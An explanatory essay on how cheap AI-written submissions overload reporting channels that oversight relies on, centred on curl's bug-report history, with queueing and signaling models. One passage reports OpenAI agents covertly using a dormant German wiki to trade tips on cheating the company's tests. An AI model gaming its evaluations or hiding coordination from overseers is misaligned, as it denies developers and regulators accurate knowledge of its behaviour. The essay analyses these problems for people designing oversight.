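# When AI-generated volume overloads the reporting channels that oversight depends on

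## What are reporting channels, and why does oversight rely on people reading them?

A reporting channel is a standing way for people outside a decision to send information to people whose job is to read it and act on it. Examples include a software company's inbox for reports of security flaws, a journal's submission system, the file in which a government agency collects comments on a proposed rule, a police tip line, and the office at a regulator that hears from whistleblowers. Overseers depend on these channels because they rarely see what they oversee firsthand. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it almost effortless to write to any of these channels, while the effort needed to check what arrives has fallen far less.

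In 2020, a serious report of a security flaw might come from a specialist who had spent a week reading source code and building an input that made the program crash in a way an attacker could exploit. The pay was modest for that sort of work. *Hackers earned $45M in the last 12 months*, in Security Magazine, reports that specialists on HackerOne, a marketplace that connects them with companies, reported 60,000 valid flaws in the year to April 2020 and received an average of $979 per flaw. In 2026, someone can paste the same code into a language model and a minute later have a report with the same headings and vocabulary, and a crash log that may be invented. Daniel Stenberg (2026), who leads the development of the data-transfer program curl, examined one such report in his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The function it blamed did not exist, and the crash and the debugging session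 were invented. Somebody still had to check the report to find that out, and Stenberg says assessing a report takes hours to days.

A report that relies on an AI model can also be true. In March 2026 Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, suspected a weakness in the Linux kernel's cryptographic code and used his firm's AI tool to look for it. SC Media reported that the tool took about an hour to find a flaw present in essentially every Linux distribution shipped since 2017. Lee wrote to the kernel's security team on 23 March, and the team started on a patch within days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel*. Lee's report and the invented report could arrive in the same inbox, and the reader couldn't tell which was true from how fluently they were written.

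### Who writes, who reads, and what the reader owes

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws in software. Freelance researchers write the reports, and the readers are a company's security staff, the maintainers of an open-source project, or hired sorters at a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. The readers owe the researcher whatever the programme's published terms promise, usually a verdict and, for a valid flaw, money.

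In peer review, scholars send a paper to a journal or conference, and an editor asks others in the field whether it is sound and worth publishing. The editor is obliged to give the scholars a decision, but the reviewers have no enforceable obligation. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of the system, treats reviewers as volunteers who decide how much time to give based on how much they expect a review to benefit science and what else they could do with that time.

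A comment docket is the official public file of a proposed rule, including the comments sent in about it. Anyone may submit a comment, from a trade association's lawyers to a single farmer, and the agency's staff read them. American courts require federal agencies to consider and answer significant comments, and a judge can throw out a rule if the agency fails to do so.

A tip line collects fragments of information about crimes or dangers from the public, often anonymously. Officers or analysts pass on what looks useful and have wide discretion over what to pursue, but a police force that failed to act on a true warning will have to explain why.

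An AI incident report is an account, sent to a developer, regulator or public database, of harm or dangerous behaviour involving an AI system. Some reports come from companies that must file them by a legal deadline. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's AI Act allows between two and fifteen days depending on the harm, and California's law on the most advanced models allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Other reports come from ordinary users. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts reports from anyone, and no law sets its editors a deadline.

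A whistleblower is someone, usually an insider, who discloses wrongdoing or danger and may suffer retaliation for it. The report may go to a company's board or to a designated government body, two of the recipients that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) considers for AI. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that Europe's general whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act. The directive requires the recipient to acknowledge a report within seven days and to tell the whistleblower what has come of it, normally within three months.

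When submissions pile up, an organization's options depend on its duty to read them. A company can close its bug bounty at short notice, but an agency cannot stop reading its docket, and a regulator that stopped reading disclosures from insiders would be giving up part of its job.

### Why the oversight of AI needs them

When a company sells an AI system to the public, outsiders can learn of problems through users' complaints, independent researchers and the press. They have no such sources for a system that the company runs only for its own staff. Kwon and Casper (2026) conclude in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators cannot reliably determine for themselves which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. They contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where inspectors work on site and have live monitoring data. California's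 law requires AI developers to submit confidential summaries of risk, but not the underlying test data, and it gives the state no independent way to verify the summaries.

A model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what it will do in the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, calls this the "evaluation gap". Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so dangerous behaviour can stay hidden until after release. The report adds that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves.

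Software can do some of the watching. Developers already run automated monitors over their systems' traffic, which is more than any human staff could read. But Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than monitors had reported 38.3% of the incidents. These were service failures, which the companies had strong commercial reasons to catch. Harm that is spread thinly across many users, or that happens on someone else's website, should be even harder for a developer's monitors to detect.

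In May and June 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) left more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a dormant German programming site. They used it as a message board to swap tips on cheating in tests that the company was running on them. A moderator noticed the first edits and removed them as spam on 2 June, according to a timeline compiled by the programmer Simon Willison. Nobody outside OpenAI recognised the edits as the work of AI agents until researchers did in late August, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet; OpenAI denied that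 any of its lawyers had done so. The European Commission said it had received an incident report from the company but would not say when. Volunteers later traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

A moderator had part of the evidence in June but mistook it for junk, and people inside the company knew weeks before the public did. Either could have given a regulator an early warning. The moderator's report would probably have looked like a trivial complaint about link spam on a little-visited site, which is a problem for anyone designing a filter to remove trivial reports.

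*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that insiders matter most in exposing corporate wrongdoing when outsiders know little about it. Past cases are consistent with this. Beri and Baker (2026) assembled 30 whistleblower cases from 1978 to 2020 for *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, and at least 90% of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation at fault. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers. The sample comes from lists of well-known cases in which the disclosure got through, so it offers little evidence about people whose reports went unanswered. Beri and Baker note that a whistleblower programme has to both attract tips and process them, but they study only how to attract them, whereas easily produced AI text does its damage by making tips harder to process.

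Systematic collection of incident reports has driven safety improvements in aviation, nuclear power and medicine, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which finds that AI still lacks the institutions to do the same. Those institutions will have to handle a large volume of reports from the start.

### Effort as a filter nobody designed

Most of these channels worked for decades without a strict limit on how much people could send, because writing something an expert would take seriously took enough work to keep the numbers down. Readers could also infer a little about the writer from that effort, since someone who spends a week on a report probably believes it and has probably checked it.

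Schneier and Sanders write in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) that institutions relied on the difficulty of writing and thinking to limit how much they received, and that the people who receive it cannot keep up now that the difficulty is gone. Their opening example is *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many came from language models. As far as the editors could tell, many of the senders had pasted the magazine's guidelines into a chatbot and submitted the result.

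In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) calls the old arrangement for research papers "proof of work", a computing term for a token that is hard to produce and easy to check. A well-organised manuscript roughly fitted that description, because an editor could see in a few minutes that somebody had put months into it. It was never strong evidence, and *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) calls it a weak signal of effort and selectivity. The paper cites a randomised experiment that shows how easily a model erodes that signal. On short professional writing tasks, people with access to ChatGPT finished in 40% less time and produced work that assessors rated 18% better. The gain in quality damages a filter based on effort as much as the gain in speed does, because readers had been judging effort by polish.

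Bug bounties rested on the same assumption. Stenberg's talk describes an earlier period when humans did the work, and a project offered money so that people would spend time and energy looking for flaws. Some people always sent worthless reports in the hope of being paid, and *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023) already lists invalid and duplicate reports as a drain on these programmes. But sending such a report used to take an evening. Casey Ellis (2026), who helped to build Bugcrowd, argues in *Needle problem?* that once a submission takes almost no effort to write and send, its validity matters much less to the sender.

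Losing the old filter is not entirely a loss, because it selected for the ability to produce expert-sounding prose rather than for having something to report. Schneier and Sanders point out that well-funded researchers could always hire help with their writing, as could the rich and powerful who wanted to persuade a legislator, while an author working in a second language paid for help or went without. A warehouse worker who had seen a scheduling system do something dangerous might never have written. Some of the new volume comes from people like that, and those who run reporting channels should want to hear from them.

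### Counting what arrives

Suppose an AI developer's incident inbox receives 100 submissions in a month. Twenty are genuine reports, meaning that each gives the reader true information relevant to the channel's purpose, whoever or whatever wrote it. The other 80 are noise, meaning that they are false, empty, duplicated or irrelevant, but they still take time to reject. Staff first triage the submissions, quickly sorting them into those to examine, hold or reject. They reject 50 at a glance and examine the other 50 properly, finding that 16 of those are genuine.

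The confirmed rate is the share of assessed submissions that turn out to be genuine, here 16 out of 50, or 32%. The miss rate is the share of genuine reports that a filter or a tired reader wrongly rejects, here 4 out of 20, or 20%. The staff can work out the confirmed rate from their own records, but they won't learn the miss rate unless they go back through the rejects, which a busy team is unlikely to do.

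Missing a real problem is usually a worse mistake than investigating a false one. In Ellis's account of security reports, chasing a false alarm takes an hour, but dismissing a real flaw leaves it in place and teaches the researcher that reporting to that queue isn't worth the trouble. The next person to find the flaw may not report it.

Overload occurs when submissions arrive faster than people can assess them, whether or not the submissions are genuine. If the imaginary staff have 50 hours a month and a proper examination takes one hour, they can just keep up with 100 reports a month when they can dismiss half at a glance. If all 100 reports were true and well documented, the staff would need 100 hours to examine them.

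Whether a machine wrote a report is a separate matter from whether the report is any good, as curl's record shows. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 5% of the year's security reports had proved genuine and that about 20% were AI slop, his term for worthless machine-made text. The remaining three-quarters or so were neither, though he suspected that a machine had produced some of those too. A year later, in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he wrote that almost every report now showed signs of AI use and that slop had stopped being a problem. Going by his figures, an AI-text detector that never erred might have passed most of the bad reports in 2025, and would have rejected nearly all the good ones in 2026. It would also flag a disclosure that an employee had asked a model to rewrite so that nobody at work could recognise her style.

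## How does cheap machine-written text make a reporting channel fail?

The number of reports a channel receives depends on how many people find it worth sending one. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) models this choice for academic journals. An author submits a paper to a leading journal if the chance of acceptance, multiplied by the reward for publishing there, exceeds the burden of submitting. Only the ratio of burden to reward matters in the model, and it equals the chance of acceptance for the least promising paper that anyone submits.

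If a bug bounty pays $500 for a valid flaw and a report takes $200 worth of work, sending the report makes financial sense only when the chance of payment is above 40%. If a language model cuts the cost to 50 cents, any chance above 0.1% is enough. Someone could spend $500 on 1,000 reports, each with a 0.1% chance of payment, and break even on average.

Many true reports fall between those two thresholds. A researcher with a hunch that had a 30% chance of being right would once have kept it to herself, but now she sends it in. Since nearly a third of such hunches are correct, making reports easier to write should bring in more genuine ones even as it lowers the confirmed rate.

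This model assumes that senders want the reader to accept each report, which isn't always true. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, Schneier and Sanders worry about lobbyists who write many letters and pretend that each comes from a different citizen. No single letter has to persuade anyone, because the lobbyist wants the letters to make an impression together. An AI agent with nothing to gain may submit something because of a badly worded instruction. The OpenAI agents that posted on a dormant German wiki stood to receive nothing from its moderator, who still had to deal with their edits. Smaller rewards would not discourage either the lobbyist or the agent.

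The model does apply to whistleblowers, but fear of retaliation deters them more than the effort of writing a report. A language model that drafts an employee's disclosure in a minute does little to reduce that fear. As writing gets easier, a channel for insiders could therefore receive a lot more noise and hear from only a few more insiders.

### What a genuine report costs the reader

Suppose that checking a report takes three hours, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, though real checks take anything from minutes to days. The time needed to find one genuine report is then three hours divided by the confirmed rate. At a confirmed rate of 15%, the reader spends 20 hours for each genuine report, and at 5%, roughly curl's rate in 2025, she spends 60.

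The time spent per genuine report rises faster as the share of genuine reports gets lower. A fall from 50% to 40% adds 1.5 hours per genuine report, while a fall from 5% to 4% adds 15 hours. A channel that has always received a fair amount of junk can therefore be overloaded by a change that looks small in its records.

### How the waiting time grows

The simplest formula for a queue, which a course note from MIT OpenCourseWare derives, is:

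mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of reports the reader can check in a week, arrivals are the number that come in, and the result is in weeks. It includes both the wait and the check itself. For a reader who can check 10 reports a week, it gives these averages:

| Arrivals per week | Mean time in the system | Mean number of reports in the system |
|---|---|---|
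| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 10 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

When arrivals rise from five reports a week to nine, the average report takes five times as long to get from arrival to completion, even though the reader can check about ten a week. Reports arrive at irregular intervals, so she is sometimes idle and sometimes has several waiting, and she can't use a free hour on Monday to check a report that arrives on Thursday. Near full capacity, she has almost no spare time to catch up after a busy week. With 12 arrivals a week, the backlog grows by about two reports every week and reaches roughly 100 after a year, or ten weeks of work.

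The formula assumes a single reader and reports that arrive independently at a steady average rate. It also assumes that checking times follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few very long ones, that the inbox has no size limit, and that nobody gives up waiting. Real channels break most of these assumptions. Reports often come in bursts, for instance after a news story or a new model release, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts. Some senders get discouraged and leave, which makes waits shorter. Reading urgent reports first changes which reports wait longer but not the average wait, provided urgent reports take as long to check as the others.

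Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, use the same formula for journal reviewers and present it as a convenient simplification. Their conclusions require only that delays get worse as arrivals approach capacity, which is probably true of any inbox with a fixed staff.

### Four causes, four remedies

Worthless reports are the best-known cause of failure, and the remedy is to make them unprofitable to send or quick to reject. Suppose the bug bounty requires a $50 deposit and keeps it if the report is wrong. A sender whose report costs 50 cents to produce now needs about a 9% chance of being right to break even, instead of 0.1%. Requiring a reproducer, a script that triggers the reported flaw, makes bad reports quicker to reject. Better detection also discourages people from sending bad submissions. In Bichler and Gopal's model, each improvement in a filter blocks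 some bad papers and deters some authors from submitting others.

A channel can also limit how many submissions each person makes. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) argues that authors usually have some idea which of their own papers are best and will choose those if they may send only a few, so the journal doesn't need to detect AI use or charge a fee. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a widely used site where researchers post papers before publication, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. A similar quota wouldn't hinder a whistleblower who makes only one report, but the channel would have to know whether two accounts belong to the same person.

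A channel can also fail because it receives too many good reports. A deposit doesn't help in that case, because honest senders get their money back, and even a perfect test for truth would let every report through. The owner has to hire more readers, deal with the most harmful problems first, or fix whatever is causing so many similar reports.

Bichler and Gopal consider the related case of papers that are correct but trivial. They compare the benefit of detecting trivial papers better with the benefit of detecting false ones better. If a journal receives three times as many trivial papers as false ones, the same improvement in detection saves three times as much reading when applied to trivial papers, not counting the effect of discouraging authors from submitting. The calculation assumes that the filter never rejects an important paper. When they drop that assumption, delays still fall,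 but less genuine work reaches the reviewers.

Copies and false names can also mislead officials about how many people hold a view. An official who receives 10,000 versions of one letter may need to study only one, but she could believe that 10,000 people agree with it. Software that compares texts used to catch much of this. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of AI in scholarly publishing, describes a demonstration that produced three differently worded manuscripts in about two hours each. None overlapped enough with any single source to trigger a similarity warning.

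The remedy for copies is to verify who is writing, or to weigh only the arguments and facts in submissions and ignore how many there are. Verification works better for a petition than for a channel that promises anonymity.

In deliberate obstruction, the sender wants to waste the reader's time. At 50 cents each, 1,000 plausible reports cost $500, and at three hours each they would take 3,000 hours to check, about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. A company that expected an employee to report it might think that worth the money, and would also be willing to lose some deposits. An overseer would need to limit how much of its readers' time any one source can take and keep some staff for reports from people it already has reason to trust. It would also need to find and punish whoever is responsible, because that person could try again if the overseer treated the obstruction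 as ordinary junk.

### Tired readers, lost reporters and closed channels

A crowded channel tends to become less accurate. Bergstrom and Gross point out that an editor with more papers must either ask the best reviewers to do more or turn to less suitable people, and the quality of review drops either way. Acceptance then depends more on chance, which encourages people with weaker papers to submit them, adding to the load. Because of this loop, a single surge in submissions can do harm for some time after it ends.

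Academic journals provide some evidence that machine-written text can make review less reliable. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites an analysis in which annual growth in journal submissions rose from 25% before ChatGPT to 59% afterwards. In a sample of 18,787 submissions, the link between acceptance and later citation also weakened. Less careful review could explain the weaker link, but so could a change in how scholars cite.

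The loop is probably weaker in security reporting, where a team can test a reported flaw before paying for it, so bad reports are less likely to be accepted. Tired readers there are more likely to reject genuine reports than to accept bad ones. If 5% of reports are genuine and a reader rejects one in five of those, the time she spends per genuine report found rises from 60 hours to 75.

Readers may also stop volunteering. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, reviewers offer less time as the papers they receive get worse, which leaves even less time for the good ones. Paid staff at a regulator can't withdraw so easily, but they can resign or move to another team.

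Genuine reporters face longer waits, and some leave. In Bichler and Gopal's numerical example, a journal can process 1.5 units of papers per period, and genuine authors could supply at most one. Genuine submissions settle at 0.97 with 0.1 units of junk and at 0.73 with 0.4 units. When junk passes about 0.68, they drop from about 0.29 to zero. Authors leave partly because of the delay and partly because the journal's approval means less once people know that it approves junk. The journal may not recover when the junk subsides, since genuine authors have no reason to return until others do.

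That collapse can happen only if the journal approves some of the junk. If it approves none, it has long delays but keeps its reputation. A public database that published false incident reports would therefore be at risk of collapse, while a security team that tests each reported flaw mostly risks delay. Delay does harm even when the reporter has other options. A researcher who hears nothing may publish the flaw before anyone has fixed it, and an employee may go to a journalist.

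An owner can also close the channel. In *curl summer of bliss*, the curl project announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports in July 2026, by form or email, and would reopen on 3 August. By then, Stenberg considered the stream of reports he was receiving much better than the previous year's, so junk alone doesn't explain the closure. Anyone who found a serious flaw in curl that month had to wait to report it to the project, however good their evidence.

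### What economists know about hidden quality

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how a reader can learn something from a person's effort even if the effort produces nothing useful. Spence imagined an employer who cannot tell workers worth 1 from workers worth 2. A given amount of education takes half as much money, time and strain for the better workers. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else, only the better workers will find it worth meeting a requirement between 1 and 2 units of education. Spence's critical assumption is that the signal is easier for better workers to get, because otherwise everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

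If a machine cuts the cost of the signal to a tenth for both groups, the employer can still separate them, but has to ask for between 10 and 20 units. If the machine cuts the cost to nothing, no requirement will separate them. An overseer could likewise ask for longer and more elaborate reports, but somebody has to read them. *The Verification Bottleneck* examines this problem in journals. As research gets easier to produce, the editor must demand broader papers to stop weak authors from imitating strong ones, and eventually checking those papers would take more reviewer time than the journal has. Easier production would not cause this harm if the editor could see the quality of a paper directly.

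In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested Spence's idea on Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for short jobs with a written proposal and a price, by measuring how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before language models spread, a proposal that fitted one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 lower price, on jobs with bids between $30 and $250. Better-fitting proposals also predicted who would complete the job. After language models spread, employers valued such proposals much less, and they no longer predicted completion. Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any written signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Workers' visible records, including their reputation on the site, explained only about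 3% of the variation in ability, so a reporter's track record may not give an overseer enough information to replace the lost signal.

Spence's argument fits bug reports fairly well. Someone who has found a real flaw already has the crash log, while a faker once had to invent a convincing one. The argument fits whistleblowing badly because Spence counts psychological strain among the burdens of sending a signal, and a frightened employee with a true story may find it far harder to write than a prankster does. Requiring effort could then deter honest employees more than pranksters. Spence also assumes that employers learn how good their workers are after hiring them and correct their beliefs, but a reader who throws out a true report rarely learns that it was true.

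*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) examines what happens when buyers can't judge quality at all. In a version of the paper's example, used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners of cars worth less than that to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. The same thing happens at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

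In a reporting channel, the reader's attention takes the place of the price. If she gives every report the quick glance that the average one deserves, people with serious reports get too little attention and may give up. But a reader can find out whether a report is true by spending time on it, whereas Akerlof's buyer finds out only after paying. Akerlof's sellers also know what they are selling, while someone who pastes code into a chatbot may sincerely believe that the flaw it describes is real. And some reporters will keep writing however badly they are treated, because the law requires it or they think lives are at stake. Akerlof's model is therefore a good reason to expect some honest reporters to leave, but a weaker reason to expect the channel to empty.

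Akerlof's remedies are guarantees, brand names and licences. The close equivalents in a reporting channel are deposits, reputation scores and accreditation, which all favour people who report often. A brand name works partly because customers can punish the seller by not coming back, but that threat means little to someone who will only ever make one disclosure.

### Is checking getting cheaper too?

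Language models and other software also help readers, and most of these problems would shrink if checking took as little effort as writing. This is already happening for claims that a computer can test. A security team can run a reproducer on an isolated machine and see within minutes whether the program crashes. Mathematicians can check a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, as Bichler and Gopal did for some of their algebra. People still have to decide whether an attacker could exploit the crash, or whether the assumptions behind the algebra describe a real journal.

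Software does much worse when it sees only the text. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which AI agents set up their own journal. Referees that saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they also flagged 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The sample is small, but those flags would have been little help in identifying which drafts were sound.

Bichler and Gopal show that delays can grow even when software speeds up checking. This happens if machine-written text adds submissions faster than the software frees up reviewers' time, which is most likely when the new submissions are correct but unimportant, because they pass a test for errors.

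Many claims about AI systems have to be checked against records that somebody else holds. If a user reports that a chatbot gave her dangerous advice, the developer may be able to find the conversation in minutes, but a regulator, however good its software, has to ask for it and trust that the copy is complete.

Checking is hardest when a claim rests on what someone said in a meeting. Suppose an employee reports that a manager told staff to leave a bad test result out of a safety report. An investigator has to find the others who were there, persuade them to talk, and look for notes or messages that support either account. A language model can write a detailed account of such a meeting even if it never took place. It can also help the investigator by searching the documents she already has and noticing a date that doesn't fit, but it can't get a frightened colleague to confirm the story.

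## What happened to programmes that receive reports of security flaws?

Security flaws are among the easier claims to check, but the programmes that receive reports of them still struggled, first with reports of invented flaws and later with reports of real ones. The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer program led by Daniel Stenberg, who has written regularly about the reports it receives since the problem began. Stenberg estimates that curl has up to 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and kitchen appliances.

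### curl's bounty and how it ended

curl started its first proper bug bounty with HackerOne in April 2019, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). It paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. For years about one report in six described a real security flaw. By early 2026 it was more like one in 20 or 30, Stenberg told an audience at FOSDEM, a conference of open-source developers. He blamed the money, and thought the hope of $10,000 explained why senders labelled every report critical. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes the talk and the remedies that Stenberg had already tried.

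curl added a question to its submission form about whether the reporter had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had. Stenberg also banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. He shamed some in public, but this deterred too few. In August 2025, people on curl's mailing list discussed accepting reports only from those with a good reputation score on HackerOne. The site had no setting for that, and anyone with a bad score could easily start again from zero.

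AI tools also produced some of curl's best reports in 2025. In August, Google's Big Sleep team, which looks for flaws with an AI agent, reported a real vulnerability. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg calls it the first accurate report curl had received that seemed to rely on AI. The next month, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of them found with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. The curl team merged about 50 fixes from that list. Rogers then sent another 47 possible problems, followed by 158 more, and few of them were obviously wrong.

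The same few maintainers were therefore receiving careful AI-assisted reports and fabricated ones at the same time. Stenberg said at FOSDEM that the problem was the people using AI. Someone who forwards whatever a chatbot produces will send nonsense, while a skilled person with a good tool and some patience can find flaws that every earlier method missed.

The project stopped paying on 31 January 2026. At the same time, it moved its reporting form from HackerOne to GitHub, where it keeps its code, so the effect of ending payments is harder to judge.

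### What arrived after the money stopped

Stenberg's first impression, on 4 February 2026, was that ending the bounty "may not make much difference". In his newsletter of 12 February, he wrote that fewer reports were coming in but that it was too early to trust the figures. The new inbox had already received some slop, as well as a valid report of a mistake that had been in the code for more than two decades.

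By 25 February the flow had "dried out substantially", he wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026). He wondered whether the people who sent junk hadn't found the new address yet, and whether they would come back if curl returned to HackerOne. The project was about to return because GitHub's form had proved unsuitable. The team couldn't publish rejected reports there, label the slop, or discuss a report without the reporter seeing the comments. GitHub also emailed the full text of every report, which could leak an unfixed flaw.

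curl reopened on HackerOne on 1 March, still without a reward, and the junk didn't come back. Stenberg gave the new figures in *High-Quality Chaos* in April. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, which had itself been more than twice as busy as earlier years. The confirmed rate had recovered to 15 or 16%, level with 2024 or slightly better.

A rough calculation shows the effect on curl's workload. If curl received 100 reports in some period of 2025, five of them genuine, it would receive 200 in a period of the same length in spring 2026, about 31 of them genuine. If each check takes three hours, as in the earlier examples, the checking time per genuine report falls from 60 hours to about 19. But total checking time doubles from 300 hours to 600, and the team has about 31 flaws to fix instead of five. For each flaw, somebody has to write a patch, work out when the mistake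 entered the code, draft a public advisory and keep the reporter informed.

Curl's maintainers were closer to giving up than before, although the confirmed rate alone suggested that the channel had recovered. Before the middle of 2026 they were getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg already worked about 50 hours a week, and he wrote on his blog that the reports took up nearly all his time and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. As of May, the project had published 188 vulnerabilities in its entire history, counted by CVEs (numbered entries in the public catalogue of known flaws), and he expected at least 60 in 2026 alone.

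*What the bliss taught us* (2026), which Stenberg published on the morning curl reopened, says the July closure went fine. One person sent a report to his private address, and he ignored it. The maintainers felt relief within days and went back to reviewing code they had neglected. Under CVE rules, curl is supposed to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg had told the people in charge that it would not, but no such case came up. Customers with paid support contracts kept their access all month, as *curl summer of bliss* had promised. No company bought a contract to get that access, which Stenberg took as a sign that commercial users weren't worried.

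This is weak evidence that closing a channel is safe. Nobody can count the flaws that people found in July and kept to themselves or sold, and Stenberg said he didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything. He had feared a pile-up of reports in August, but in his newsletter of 14 August 2026 he described the report rate as still rather low. He had also just banned a researcher whose AI had badly misled him, so slop had not stopped entirely.

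### Why curl doesn't ignore the reports

Reports picked up again in the autumn. Over a weekend in mid-October and the days that followed, curl received about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026. In *ignore the slop*, he responded to people who had been telling him to ignore the AI slop. He wrote that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI, and that most were accurate but far too long. A flaw leaves users just as exposed whether a machine or a person finds it. Some of the maintainers also sell support for curl and have contracts that require them to ship secure releases.

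The curl project also cannot save time by dismissing every minor report, because the CVE system lets reporters appeal. If curl refuses to register a real vulnerability, another body will register it instead.

The best argument for reading every report had arrived a few weeks earlier, when one described a curl flaw serious enough for the team to bring its next release forward by a few weeks. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced this flaw, rated HIGH on a scale of LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH and CRITICAL, along with 21 lesser ones, all for release on 14 October. Anthropic had found the serious one, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 14 November 2026. curl's previous HIGH dated from October 2023, and Stenberg had remarked in the first half of 2026 that almost nobody finds terrible vulnerabilities in curl any more. A tired maintainer who had seen only minor flaws for three years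 could reasonably have expected this one to be minor too.

### Handling minor flaws in public

Software projects usually keep a reported flaw secret until they have fixed it. From 26 October, curl asked people to post flaws that looked LOW or MEDIUM in severity openly on GitHub, and kept the private form for anything worse. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains the change. In recent years the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions were below HIGH, so the rule removes most of the work from the private inbox. People who are unsure can still write privately, and the maintainers will tell them where the report belongs.

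A curl maintainer tags each public report for assessment, and anyone may comment on whether the problem is real and how much it matters. The team then grades it LOW or MEDIUM, or decides it is an ordinary bug with no security consequence, and outsiders can dispute that verdict. *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) distinguishes between making a flaw public and publishing it: the problem is visible on curl's pages immediately, but the entry reaches the CVE database, where most security tools look for it, only when a fixed version is out.

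Stenberg conceded that none of this reduces the work a report requires, but he hoped more people would share it. He had also noticed that researchers pointed their AI models at each newly announced fix to look for similar mistakes nearby, and he wanted to make use of this. If they could see a fix before the release, they might find those mistakes in time.

Attackers can also read the reports, which gives them somewhat longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. Stenberg accepted that risk for flaws that are "not terrible". Someone might also mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and post it publicly, but he considered this unlikely because researchers almost never understate their findings. He is probably right about people who hope for credit, but the assumption would be unsafe in a channel whose reporters don't understand what they have seen, like the wiki moderator who mistook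 the work of OpenAI's agents for spam. An overseer also couldn't post an insider's disclosure publicly for strangers to assess.

The first weeks went fairly well. In the week before Stenberg's newsletter of 21 November 2026, curl received eight reports and confirmed none as security flaws. The reports were already in curl's public bug tracker, so downgrading them to ordinary bugs took almost no effort. New volunteers picked problems from the tracker and sent in fixes. More than 200 people had contributed code during the year, a record for the project, and five of the newcomers had already made ten or more contributions.

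Some of the work had only changed form, though. Stenberg was now spending more of his time reviewing volunteers' code, which they had often written with AI and, he suspected, sometimes didn't understand. In October the project had cut the number of proposed changes anyone may have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI. The public system also makes vulnerability reports harder to count. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of 5 December 2026 that he could no longer do so easily, because most reports now went straight to GitHub.

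### Forty-five findings in one email

In late October a curl maintainer signed the project up for OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic uses AI to search important open-source programs for vulnerabilities. The first results arrived on 5 November, in an automated email that announced 45 of them. At the rate of eight reports a week that curl saw later that month, this was more than five weeks' worth. Each finding came with a reproducer, and many came with a suggested fix. Stenberg entered them into GitHub over several days to spare his colleagues, and gave the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026):

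| curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The finding in the last row recommended replacing correct code with code that would have created the vulnerability the finding described.

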